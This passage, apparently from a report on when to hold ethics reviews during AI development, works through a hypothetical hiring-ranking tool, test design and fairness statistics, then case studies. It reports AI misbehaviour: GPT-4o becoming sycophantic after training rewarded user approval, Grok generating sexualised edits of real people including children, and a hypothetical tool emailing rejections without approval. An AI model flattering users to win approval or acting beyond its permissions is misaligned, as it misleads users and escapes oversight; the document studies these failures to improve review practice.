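If the harm were much greater, above H = 260, a single review just before launch would also be worth more than one at the test stage, because the extra flaws it catches would outweigh the cost of late repairs. This assumes that managers repair everything the panel finds. If pressure to ship led them to repair only half of it, the review just before launch would be worth 2.5 instead of 6 in the original example. The test-stage review would then be better however great the harm, as long as managers still acted on all of its findings.

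The employer can run more than one review. A design review finds 20% of flaws, which leaves a 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 chance of an unnoticed flaw. A test-stage review then adds 0.16 × 0.6 × 85 − 1 = 7.16, bringing the total value to 10.08. After both reviews, the chance of an unnoticed flaw is 0.16 × 0.4 = 0.064. A third review just before launch adds 0.064 × 0.7 × 50 − 1 = 1.24, for a total of 11.32.

This is a reason to add a review at the test stage while still doing the first one at the design stage. An employer that skipped the design review and waited for the tests would get 9.2 instead of 10.08. The gap looks small because the calculation assumes that every flaw costs the same to repair at a given stage, although some are much more expensive to repair late.

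### When a second review adds little

The ranking tool's purpose might be wrong. Perhaps it should have scored a work sample instead of predicting the employer's past decisions. At the design stage, the team could make this change for 2 units. Once tests exist, it would have to collect new data, train another model and rewrite many of the tests. If this cost 120 units, the repair would cost more than the harm it prevented. An employer that followed the calculation would leave the flaw alone, so the second review would have wasted 1 unit, and only the design review could have helped.

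This result also shows why the employer should not base the decision on the formula alone. Applicants suffer the harm and the employer pays for the repair, yet the formula subtracts one from the other as if both fell on the same people. Applicants whom the tool treats unjustly could reasonably say that the cost of fixing it is not their problem. The panel may therefore have to recommend withdrawing the tool even when the calculation favours keeping it.

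A second review may also find too few flaws to be worthwhile. The example assumes that the test-stage panel catches 60% of the flaws that the design panel missed. But the design panel may have found the easy ones, and the remaining flaws may be in behaviour that no test covers. If the second panel finds only 10% of what the first missed, the net gain is 0.16 × 0.1 × 85 − 1 = 0.36. The net gain falls to zero at about 7%.

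That standard is easy to meet when a review costs little and the possible harm is serious. The employer should still be suspicious of a second review in which the same people read the same document without any new results, because it would cost about as much as a good review and probably find much less.

### Money already spent

By the time tests exist, the employer has paid for data, training and much of the integration work. Under the readiness-level framework, it committed money and staff to the product at Level 5, two levels before the test-stage review. Managers may then fall for the sunk cost fallacy and want to continue because they have already spent so much, even though that money is gone whatever they decide.

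In the calculation, F should include only what the employer would still have to spend or give up. If the team has spent 40 units on a model and needs 15 to repair it, F is 15. A manager who adds the two figures will think the repair costs 55 and may refuse it.

Correcting the arithmetic may not change the manager's mind. It is more practical for the design panel to write down, before the employer has spent much money, which test results would stop the project or send it back. For example, the panel could require a return to Level 4 if women rank lower than equally qualified men for warehouse jobs. Managers could still overrule this later, but they would have to explain why they abandoned their own rule.

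Even if the employer fixed only half of the flaws that a test-stage panel found, a single review at that stage would be worth 4.1, compared with 2.92 for the design review. Sunk costs are also higher just before launch, which justifies holding an early review as well, but not skipping the test-stage review and waiting.

### Reviewers who trust the first assessment

People often stay too close to the first estimate they see, which psychologists call anchoring. Suppose the ranking tool's design assessment rates the risk to people with employment gaps as low. The test-stage panel reads this first, then sees a modest difference in the test results and takes it as confirmation of the low rating. If the panel hadn't read the assessment, it might have asked for another test.

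Anchoring would reduce d, the chance that the second review finds a flaw, and could bring its value close to the 0.36 in the earlier example. The employer can limit this by giving the panel the test results before the old assessment. Each reviewer could write down their concerns separately before the panel compares them with what the first panel expected. This takes a little longer, but it keeps the earlier record useful, because the panel could look next at where the new results differ from the old prediction.

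The employer can also bring in people who had no part in the first assessment. Collingridge had a related worry about dogmatism, his term for when those who favour an established technology avoid criticism of it. Genus and Stirling explain that he thought dogmatism flourished when scrutiny was too light or when the people responsible for scrutiny could not form independent views. A panel made up entirely of the ranking tool's developers would have this problem even with excellent test results.

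One drawback of independence is that outsiders need time to understand the product. Fiedler, Remmers and Ammon (2025), in *Ethics consultation for integrating ethics in technology readiness levels (TRL)*, propose closer collaboration, with ethics consultation as part of the development process. A consultant who works with the team could notice a problem months before a scheduled review. But a consultant who helped design the ranking tool would find it harder to recommend dropping it, so the employer might want the consultant to brief the panel without voting.

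### Training data and other choices that are hard to undo

Some decisions, such as the choice of training data, are already hard to reverse when the first useful test results arrive. A team usually can't remove what a trained model learned from a particular set of records, so it has to change the data and repeat at least some of the training.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, dealt with a problem of this kind before it released its Kimi K3.1 Pro model in October 2026. Kimi is an open-weight model, meaning the company publishes the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, so anyone can download and run it. Moonshot had noticed that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training progressed, although nobody had set out to train a hacking model. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced this skill to security material in its general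 training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts.

Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the core of the Linux operating system. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Removing the material therefore cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since K3.

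The case supports part of the argument for a review once tests exist. Moonshot could not have measured the model's cyberattack skill from a plan, and it acted while it still controlled the model. Constantin notes that nobody can recall an open model after people have downloaded it, so a review after release would have come too late. Moonshot wanted only to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models could do in cyberattacks, not to eliminate the skill, and it argued that open models also help defenders check their software.

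But the example also shows that a late correction may achieve little. Moonshot changed two stages of training and still released a model that could exploit most of the flaws in its test. According to Maier, the announcement gives no figures for computing, so the cost of the change is unknown. A smaller company might not have been able to afford it.

The employer would face a similar problem on a smaller scale if tests showed that the ranking tool had learned to mark down women from one region's hiring records. The employer could remove those records and retrain the model, but other regions' records might contain the same pattern, and the team might need to collect new data. If this raised the cost of repair at the test stage from 15 to 60, the value of a single review at that stage would fall from 9.2 to 3.8. The review would still be worthwhile, but the employer would have done better to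 examine the records before training.

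## How do ethical concerns become tests, and what do the tests miss?

The Level 7 panel can use test results only if somebody has turned its concerns into tests. "The ranking tool might be unfair to people who took time off work" is a reasonable concern, but a computer can't check it in that form.

### From a concern to a test

The team has to fill in six things. The table shows what it might write about gaps in employment.

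| Step | Entry for the ranking tool |
|---|---|
| Concern | The tool may penalise people for time away from work |
| People affected | Carers, people who have been ill, former prisoners, people who lost their jobs |
| Observable behaviour | An application falls down the list when it has a gap and is otherwise the same |
| Test | Add a six-month gap to each of 500 past applications and rank it again among the same applicants |
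| Threshold | No application falls more than 20 places in a list of 900 |
| Owner | The head of recruitment, who can delay the release |

Much of the original concern can disappear when the team picks an observable behaviour to test. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes a social science framework that separates a background concept, which includes the different things people mean by a word, from the systematised concept, the measuring instrument and the resulting measurements. The ranking tool's team has narrowed "fair to people with gaps" to a change in rank. Someone else might think fairness means counting three years of caring for a parent as experience. The test would not detect that the tool fails to do this, so the team should record that it chose the narrower meaning.

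When choosing a test, it helps to start with the decision that the score will affect. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) chooses a measure for medical models by working out who acts on the score and whom each kind of error hurts. For a sepsis alarm, it prioritizes comparing missed cases between groups, because a late alarm can kill. With the ranking tool, a recruiter loses a few minutes if an unqualified person is placed near the top, but a qualified person placed near the bottom may lose the chance of a job. The team should therefore compare how often the tool ranks qualified people too low in each group.

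The panel should set the threshold before anyone sees the result. If the team already knows that a gap moves an application down 35 places, a limit of 40 will seem sensible. In its particle physics case, *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* recommends writing down metrics and expected results in advance, which would help here too. The developers shouldn't choose the threshold alone, because it determines how much unequal treatment the employer will accept.

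Finally, the test needs an owner. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* starts by naming a person for each role, then sets out who is responsible at each stage. Without an owner, the employment-gap test could fail every night for a month while each team assumed another was dealing with it.

### Five kinds of test

A slice test would measure the ranking tool's results separately for women applying to warehouses, or for people who used the text-only form. Suppose the tool ranks 92% of all qualified applicants high enough for a recruiter to see them, but only 70% of those who used the form. If 2% of applicants use the form, closing that gap would raise the overall figure by less than half a point, so nobody would notice the problem from the average.

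A metamorphic test alters the input in a known way and checks whether the output changes, or stays the same, as it should. The employment-gap test is an example. The team can run it without knowing who would have been the best employee, which is useful because the employer never learns how rejected applicants would have performed.

In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) built tests for language models that compare two résumés. For each real job description, they generated a résumé that met exactly the required qualifications. They then made a second version by removing one to three of those qualifications, or by adding one to three that the employer would prefer. A valid screener should always pick the better résumé. They also reworded the original résumé and gave each copy different signs of race and gender. The screener should call a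 tie between these copies.

The models, all from 2025 or earlier, were less accurate when the candidates differed only slightly. When one candidate had one more qualification than the other, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, picked the better candidate in 87% or 93% of pairs, depending on which model had written the résumés. When the difference was three qualifications, it did so in 99% of pairs. When most models made a mistake, they chose neither candidate rather than the weaker one. When the candidates were equally qualified, most models still picked one more than 10% of the time. When the researchers required a choice, the models generally selected white men least often, which a team looking only for bias against minorities would have missed.

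*Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) describes changing the applicant's name as common practice in this research, and also measures how stable a ranking remains when applicants' demographic details change. The ranking tool's team could easily change names too, but a new name leaves other clues in place, such as membership in a women's football club. Castleman and colleagues found that models generally did worse on equal pairs when an award or membership revealed the candidate's group than when only the name suggested it.

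A fixed reference dataset, which Lavin and his co-authors call a "golden dataset", is a stored set of examples that the team runs through every version of the model. The employer might keep 2,000 past applications for this. If a new version has the same accuracy but moves 60 applicants with foreign qualifications down the list, the team can examine those 60 applications to look for the reason. The team needs to add examples occasionally, because the original set can't show how the tool handles types of jobs that the employer has introduced since.

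Data intervention tests look for errors in the data, as it enters the system and at later stages. For example, the team could submit an application from the text-only form with the driving licence field missing. The software should stop and report an error. If it fills in "no licence" and carries on, it will rank qualified drivers as unqualified, and the model's accuracy may hardly change. This is why Lavin and his co-authors advise against judging data quality by model performance.

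Stress tests run the system under difficult or unusual conditions. For the ranking tool, the team might use applications from a region that was missing from the training data, or simulate the week after a factory closes, when 5,000 people apply with nearly identical work histories. Both are examples of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was built on and the data it receives in use. Some researchers use "stress test" more broadly, to include slice and metamorphic tests. Shadow tests on live applications come later, at Level 8.

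### Is the group large enough?

Suppose a slice test compares two groups of qualified applicants. An applicant counts as wrongly rejected if the tool ranks them too low for any recruiter to see. In group A, this happens to 100 of 1,000 people, or 10%. In group B, it happens to 16 of 100, or 16%. The gap is 6 percentage points, but chance might explain some or all of it, because a different hundred people from group B would have produced a slightly different figure. The usual estimate of this uncertainty is the standard error:

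standard error = √(0.10 × 0.90 / 1,000 + 0.16 × 0.84 / 100) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 points

95% interval = 6 ± 1.96 × 3.8 ≈ −1.4 to 13.4 points

The tool could therefore wrongly reject group B slightly less often than group A, or more than twice as often. If group B also had 1,000 people and the rates stayed the same, the interval would be about 3.1 to 8.9 points, and the panel could be fairly confident that the gap was real.

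A reviewer must therefore ask whether the suite can detect the harm. If the true gap is 6 points, a test with 100 people in group B will produce an interval that excludes zero only about 35% of the time. The gap would have to be about 12 points for that test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. For an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point gap, the team would need about 365 qualified applicants from group B.

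Some groups are too small for a test to show that they are disadvantaged. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated how large a group must be for a test of unequal outcomes to be useful. If 90% of all applicants are rejected, a group whose members are all rejected needs at least 35 members for the difference to be statistically significant. This matters for the ranking tool because recruiters will never contact most applicants. A test on 20 former prisoners could not show that the tool disadvantaged them, even if it ranked all 20 at the bottom.

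Ferrara and colleagues also criticise fixed thresholds, which are the same for a group of 10 and a group of 10,000. The four-fifths rule from US employment guidance, for instance, flags a group whose selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. In the example above, recruiters see 84% of group B's qualified applicants and 90% of group A's. The ratio is 93%, so the tool passes whether group B has 100 people or 1,000, although the larger sample gives good evidence of a gap.

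*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a score that counts only the part of a gap that sampling noise can't plausibly explain, measured as the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval. The ranking tool would score 0 with 100 people in group B and about 3.1 points with 1,000. A panel that saw only the 0 might think the tool was fair. As Roy and colleagues point out, a clean result can mean that there is no disparity, that the audit examined the wrong features, or that the group was too small. The panel should also see the group sizes and intervals, and the assessment should list group B as unresolved.

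The employer might resolve it by adding more years of applications, if hiring practices haven't changed much. It could combine several small groups, but this might hide a problem that affects only one of them. Or it could use metamorphic tests, since the team can add a prison sentence to 1,000 applications without having to find 1,000 former prisoners. That would show how the tool reacts to the prison sentence itself, but not to the other ways former prisoners' applications tend to differ.

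Testing many groups creates the opposite problem. If the tool treats 20 groups equally and the team tests each at the 95% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%, assuming the tests are independent. The team can use a stricter standard for each group, but this makes small groups even harder to assess.

### Harms outside the test suite

A test suite covers only what somebody thought to check. The team might test for gender and employment gaps but never consider applicants whose surnames contain characters the software can't read. Inviting applicants to suggest tests would help, as would reviewing complaints about the current hiring process.

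Software can also search the results for groups that the model serves badly, but it doesn't reliably find them. In simulations for *FairTree* (2026), an existing search tool called SliceLine found no effect in any of 24 conditions at its default setting. The best setting depended partly on the size of the effect, which a team wouldn't know in advance. A search is also limited to the information in the data, so if the application form doesn't ask about disability, the software can't compare disabled applicants with others.

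### Measures that stand in badly for a value

Sometimes the team identifies the right harm but measures the wrong thing. The ranking tool's accuracy measures how well it matches past hiring decisions, so copying any bias in them raises the score. Slice tests have the same problem if they use past decisions to define who was "qualified". They would count people whom recruiters wrongly turned down as unqualified, and so leave out the people they should protect. The employer could instead ask several recruiters to judge a sample of applications again, using written criteria and without seeing names or addresses.

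Published tests have similar weaknesses. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing language models. Most came with a definition of what they measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. An employer that buys a model with a good published fairness score therefore can't assume that the score reflects fairness in hiring.

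The score might not measure fairness at all. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks rank models. Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept often agreed only weakly. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of bias, ranked models more like reasoning tests did than like other bias tests did. It may therefore reward reasoning ability, and a model could improve its score without becoming less biased.

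### Equal scores and different behaviour

Two models can have the same test score and still treat people differently. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning examples from the same source that the team kept out of training. The random numbers from which training starts may determine which of these models the team gets.

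The researchers trained models repeatedly, changing only those random numbers. In one experiment, 100 language models judged how similar two sentences were, and their scores on the standard test ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers then measured how closely each model's links between occupations and gender followed the actual share of women in each occupation. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A company that trained one model and looked only at its standard score would not have known whether it relied heavily on gender stereotypes.

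They found the same problem in medicine. Ten models for detecting eye disease performed similarly on photographs from the types of camera used in training, but varied more on photographs from a new type. Ten models for skin conditions also differed from one another in accuracy on some skin types. The researchers checked whether small samples could explain this. For one skin type, with 798 images, the variation looked systematic, though they called the result exploratory. Another type had only 109 images, too few for a reliable conclusion.

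These models are old, but buyers can still face a similar problem. When Castleman and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on software jobs, both picked the better candidate 94% of the time. When comparing equally qualified nurses, Gemini correctly called a tie in 98% of pairs and GPT-5 in 84%. Different companies trained these two models, so this wasn't a repeat of the 2020 experiment, but an employer that compared them only on software jobs could have chosen the worse one for hiring nurses.

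Lavin and his co-authors recommend the Level 7 tests partly because they help with underspecification. The ranking tool's team could train five versions from different random numbers, run the full suite on each and reject any that failed. This would take more computing time but would show how much the results depend on the random numbers. The versions that passed could still differ in ways that no test covers.

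### Being right every time

Most tests report how often a model is right on a single try. This can make a language model look more dependable than it is, because the model may answer the same question differently next time or fail when someone changes a minor detail.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured the difference in November 2026. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 families of four closely related versions. The researchers ran each question six times on 18 models and used the results to estimate how often a model would get a whole family right, with four tries at each version and no mistakes in all 16. These are the results for the five best models:

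| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |

Some of this drop comes from requiring a model to get all 16 right. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes had been spread at random, it would have done so only about 70% of the time. It did much better because its mistakes were concentrated in a few questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

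A single version of a question was often misleading. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, but the models made very few errors on the other three. A team that had tested only one of those three versions would have thought the models could do the task.

The figures don't show how often these models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Mistakes in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, so a tool that reads typed applications should do better than one that reads scanned documents. The comparison with people is also limited. Volunteers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but each tried a question only once, so their consistency is unknown.

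If the employer uses a language model to rank applicants, it should run each metamorphic test several times, with several wordings, and count any failure. Inconsistency is itself unfair to applicants. Two people with the same qualifications could end up hundreds of places apart because the model happened to give different answers.

### Questions that no test settles

Tests can measure fairness in different ways, but even a perfect test suite would leave the panel to decide which measure matters more. Suppose 50% of group A's applicants are qualified, but only 30% of group B's. If the tool shows recruiters every qualified applicant and nobody else, it misses no qualified person in either group, but recruiters see a larger share of group A. To equalise the shares, the tool would have to hide qualified people from group A or show unqualified people from group B. The panel might also ask why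 fewer people in group B have the qualifications, and whether the job really requires them.

A product can also wrong people without harming them. For example, the ranking tool might use an applicant's medical history without her consent and put her first on the list. If she gets the job, a test of outcomes would record a success, but she could still reasonably object to the employer's use of her medical history. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) notes that researchers sometimes confuse wrongs with harms when they evaluate models, and warns that tests of contested ideas such as fairness can create a false sense of certainty.

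Tests also can't show whether the tool should exist. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* puts a related question at the start of development, which is whether AI would bring a net benefit over the status quo. Tests can partly answer that question. If recruiters now read the first 2,000 applications and ignore the rest, the team can measure whether the tool would find more of the qualified people. The panel would still have to decide whether the employer may rank people who don't know about the tool and can't appeal, and whether it should hire more recruiters instead.

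## Which harms appear late?

Some harms can't show up in tests because they depend on people, places or connections that the tests leave out. For example, after a year of using a tool that ranks applicants, a recruiter may stop reading applications, which no check on a developer's computer would reveal. Other harms only seem late because the team didn't look for them earlier, or knew about them and released the product anyway. An extra review helps when nobody has looked, but if managers already know about the harm, it helps only if the reviewers can stop the release.

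### Suresh and Guttag's seven sources

Harini Suresh and John Guttag, computer scientists at MIT, traced harms to the point in development where they begin. Their paper, *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (2021), lists seven sources. The last column gives examples for the ranking tool.

| Source | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The data accurately describes an unfair world | Managers hired few women for warehouses |
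| Representation bias | The data has too few examples of some people | One region kept hardly any records |
| Measurement bias | A feature or label is a poor substitute for what the team wants to know | "Was hired" stands in for "would do the job well" |
| Aggregation bias | One model applies the same pattern to groups that differ | Gaps between jobs are normal in seasonal work but not in office work |
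| Learning bias | Choices in training widen differences in performance | The team maximises overall accuracy at a small group's expense |
| Evaluation bias | The test data doesn't resemble the people the system will serve | The team tests mostly on office applications |
| Deployment bias | People use the system for a different problem from the one it was meant to solve | Managers use the scores to choose whom to lay off |

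A team can look for the first six of Suresh and Guttag's seven sources of harm in its data and test results. The seventh, deployment bias, has to cover most of what happens after release. In one of their examples, a score predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime, but a court might use it to decide the length of a sentence.

The paper mainly concerns models that make predictions about people. It appeared a year before ChatGPT, before chatbots had hundreds of millions of users and before image editors were built into social networks. It also predates agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as visiting websites and running programs. If an agent breaks into a website, the harm has little to do with bias in the paper's sense. Deployment bias is therefore too broad a category for planning reviews of these products, and sorting late harms by what keeps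 them hidden helps.

### Seven reasons a harm stays hidden

The table's third column gives the earliest stage at which a team could observe each harm, even if the harm's full extent becomes clear only later.

| Why the harm stays hidden | Example for the ranking tool | Earliest stage | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | A new type of job attracts applicants unlike those in the old records | Testing | Hold back a whole region or the latest year, then test on it |
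| Mismatch with the work around the tool | Recruiters have ten minutes for each list | Problem choice | Watch recruiters work and ask who will act on each score |
| Reliance on outputs | Recruiters stop checking low-ranked applications | Integration | Plant mistakes in trial lists and count how many recruiters catch |
| Feedback loops | The tool learns from hires that its own rankings influenced | Testing | Simulate several rounds of retraining |
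| Many users or long use | Dozens of employers buy the tool, so the same person ranks low everywhere | Limited release | Follow the same people over time and compare them with non-users |
| Misuse at scale | A website sells wording that pushes any application to the top | Testing | Pay people to try to abuse the tool |
| Actions through real accounts | The tool gains access to email and rejects applicants without approval | Integration | Connect it to imitation accounts and record every action |

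When testing for distribution shift, holding back the latest year of applications is often more realistic than holding back a random sample, because the tool will always rank people who apply after its training data ends. This can also help reveal underspecification, since models that score equally on familiar data may perform differently on the new year. The team needs to monitor incoming applications for changes it couldn't test for in advance.

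A mismatch between a system and the place it will be used can be visible before a model exists. *Beyond Model Readiness* describes two projects in a large public school system. One estimated young children's body measurements from photographs, and the other looked for early learning problems in recordings of them reading. The photograph project had an early model within two months, but extending data collection to more schools took over six months longer because each site had to agree. The project also needed someone to help the children the system flagged. Before the speech project could expand, internal reviewers required formal referral routes, limits on who could see a child's risk score, and measures against stigmatising labels. The paper uses these cases to motivate its own framework, so they illustrate the framework but do not test it. Still, the reviewers found these problems by asking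 about the schools, and a more accurate model would not have solved them.

To measure reliance, the employer could give recruiters 20 trial lists and place one excellent applicant around rank 600 in each. If recruiters find only two of these 20 people, their supervision isn't protecting applicants. The result will probably be too optimistic, because people pay more attention when they know someone is studying them. Recruiters may also trust the tool more after months without an obvious mistake, so the employer should repeat the trial once they are used to it.

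Feedback loops can turn a small difference into a large one. Suppose women make up 45% of the employer's hires, and each yearly retraining on recent hires reduces their share by a tenth. The share would be 40.5% after one year and about 27% after five. A test of the first version would show only the first drop, though a simulation could show the later ones if its assumptions about recruiters were roughly right. Once the tool is in use, the employer could collect some data that the tool hadn't influenced by having recruiters read a random sample of applications without seeing the scores.

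Other harms are too rare for a test of ordinary size. If a harm occurs in a fraction p of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent conversations is:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in every 100,000 conversations. A test of 10,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of including one, and the team would need about 300,000 for a 95% chance. If 500 million people each had one conversation a week, about 5,000 of them would receive a dangerous answer each week. Testers can improve their odds by concentrating on risky subjects, but these odds apply only to harms they can recognise in a single conversation, which excludes dependence that develops over six months.

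Testers can establish before release that a product will do something harmful on request. How many people will misuse it this way becomes clear later, because that depends on the product's audience and price, and on how easily users can share the results.

Testing an agent on an imitation website can miss harms, because the imitation has only the weaknesses its designers gave it and a real website may have others. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government security agency, advises increasing an agent's autonomy only as confidence in it grows, and monitoring its behaviour and use of tools continuously. For the ranking tool, this could mean letting it draft emails for several months before it may send any.

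### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please people. It flattered them and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

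OpenAI had run stored tests of the update's mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and experts had spent time talking to the model. Safety tests mostly covered what a malicious user could do with it, but also its answers on subjects such as suicide. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings and behaviour with those of other users. The stored test results generally looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it.

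None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work wasn't yet part of the release process. Some of the expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers instead of their impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

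The company's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial separately, but together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that got a thumbs-up from users, who sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. The small user trial was poorly suited to finding the problem because it also relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well in it.

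After the release, OpenAI watched early use for two days and decided by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the only evidence was testers' judgement. Until then, it had used tests for problems such as deception more to track progress than to stop a release. It also planned an optional early trial for some updates.

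A review at the test-suite stage could have caught the flattery, because it was visible in single conversations. A metamorphic test could have presented the same poor business plan twice, once as the user's own idea and once as a stranger's, and compared the model's opinions. The team would have had to run this test on the combined update, since the separate changes had looked harmless. However, OpenAI did hold something close to such a review. It had results, doubts from experts and time to stop, so better timing alone would not have helped. It needed a test for a risk it already knew about, or a rule that gave those doubts more weight.

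Slower effects are harder to detect. OpenAI admits in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it focused on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Its second account adds that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year before. No test of single answers could have shown what months of flattery would do to someone who relied on ChatGPT for such advice. OpenAI knew about the general risk when it released the update, but nothing in its accounts suggests that it knew how bad this version was.

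### Google's eye screening in Thai clinics

An older case shows what can go wrong when the model works as intended. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) describes a study of a Google system in 11 Thai clinics in 2018 and 2019. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to specialists elsewhere, and patients could wait up to ten weeks for a result. Google's system could assess a photograph while the patient was still there.

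Earlier studies had tested the model on stored photographs and found it about as accurate as specialists. The designers made it reject any photograph too poor for a reliable assessment, and in the first six months it rejected 21% of the 1,838 images that nurses submitted. Pupils need to be wide for a good photograph, and they widen in the dark, but only two of the clinics had a dedicated room that staff could darken. Nurses were frustrated when the system refused slightly blurred images that they thought they could read themselves.

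The study's rules required patients with rejected images to see a specialist at a hospital, which could mean a long journey and a day without pay, so some nurses discouraged patients from taking part. Slow internet connections caused further delays, and at one clinic a two-hour outage halved the number of people screened that day.

The researchers changed the rules so that a specialist would review a rejected image and the patient's records before deciding whether a hospital visit was necessary. They also worked with nurses on how to use the system at future sites. Retraining the model would not have fixed most of these difficulties, because its accuracy was not the main problem.

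A panel with only the usual test results would probably have missed the harm. If the team had tested on every photograph from ordinary clinics, including poor-quality ones, the panel might have seen the rejection rate, but it would still have needed to know what happened to patients after a rejection. The team did not foresee the bright rooms, the weak connections or the distance to the hospital, but a visit to a few clinics before the system arrived could have revealed them. Google found these problems during a study in a limited number of clinics, when it could still change the procedure, which is a good argument for a trial between testing and full release.

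### Grok's sexualised image edits

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, is available inside his social network X. In December 2025, xAI added its image-editing tools to X, letting anyone with an account alter a photograph by describing the change. Users soon asked Grok to undress real women, and in some cases children, and Grok posted the results on X.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit organisation, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that these figures come from an AI-assisted analysis of 20,000 images from a total of 4.6 million. The estimate for children must therefore rest on about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone could move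 it by about a fifth in either direction. The New York Times (2026), which counted more conservatively and included only images of women, found at least 1.8 million.

*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reports that X's safety teams repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. Someone who worked on the image generator had often seen requests to undress people since the spring, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them. X's filters mostly looked for copies of known illegal images, so they would not automatically recognise a newly edited one. For most of 2025, xAI's safety team had only two or three people, and safety staff at X struggled to find out whom to contact at xAI.

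Much of this account comes from anonymous former employees, and neither company answered the newspaper's detailed questions. CNN separately cited one source who said Musk had resisted guardrails for Grok. Musk has said that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal, that he knew of no naked images of minors, and that the company fixes the problem when a manipulated request gets through.

X also had a formal process that should have covered the risk. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, very large platforms must assess the risks of their services every year. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) points out that none of X's three reports assessed Grok. One of them classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it was either part of X's service or a related system.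 In Britain, the regulator Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into several possible failures by X, including failure to update its risk assessments before making significant changes to its service.

A review at the test-suite stage would easily have caught this harm. Testers could have used photographs of consenting adult volunteers, and a dozen requests would probably have been enough to show that Grok complied. A review of the integration with X could have considered what would happen when millions of people had the same editor and could see each other's results. Only the exact number of images could not have been known before the release. If the employees' account is right, the companies had foreseen the harm and released the tool anyway, so another review could have helped only if the reviewers had the power to delay the December launch.

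After the public reaction, the companies limited Grok's image generation to paying accounts, and X announced that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing wherever such images were illegal. X said it would do the same in the separate Grok app, but Siddiqui and colleagues found that users in the United States could still make the images there. The EU has since banned "nudification" apps. Daily downloads of Grok were 72% higher between 1 and 19 January than in the same part of December. The scandal may not have caused the increase, but a company that gains users during a scandal has less commercial reason to prevent the next one.

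### The Medicare portal breach

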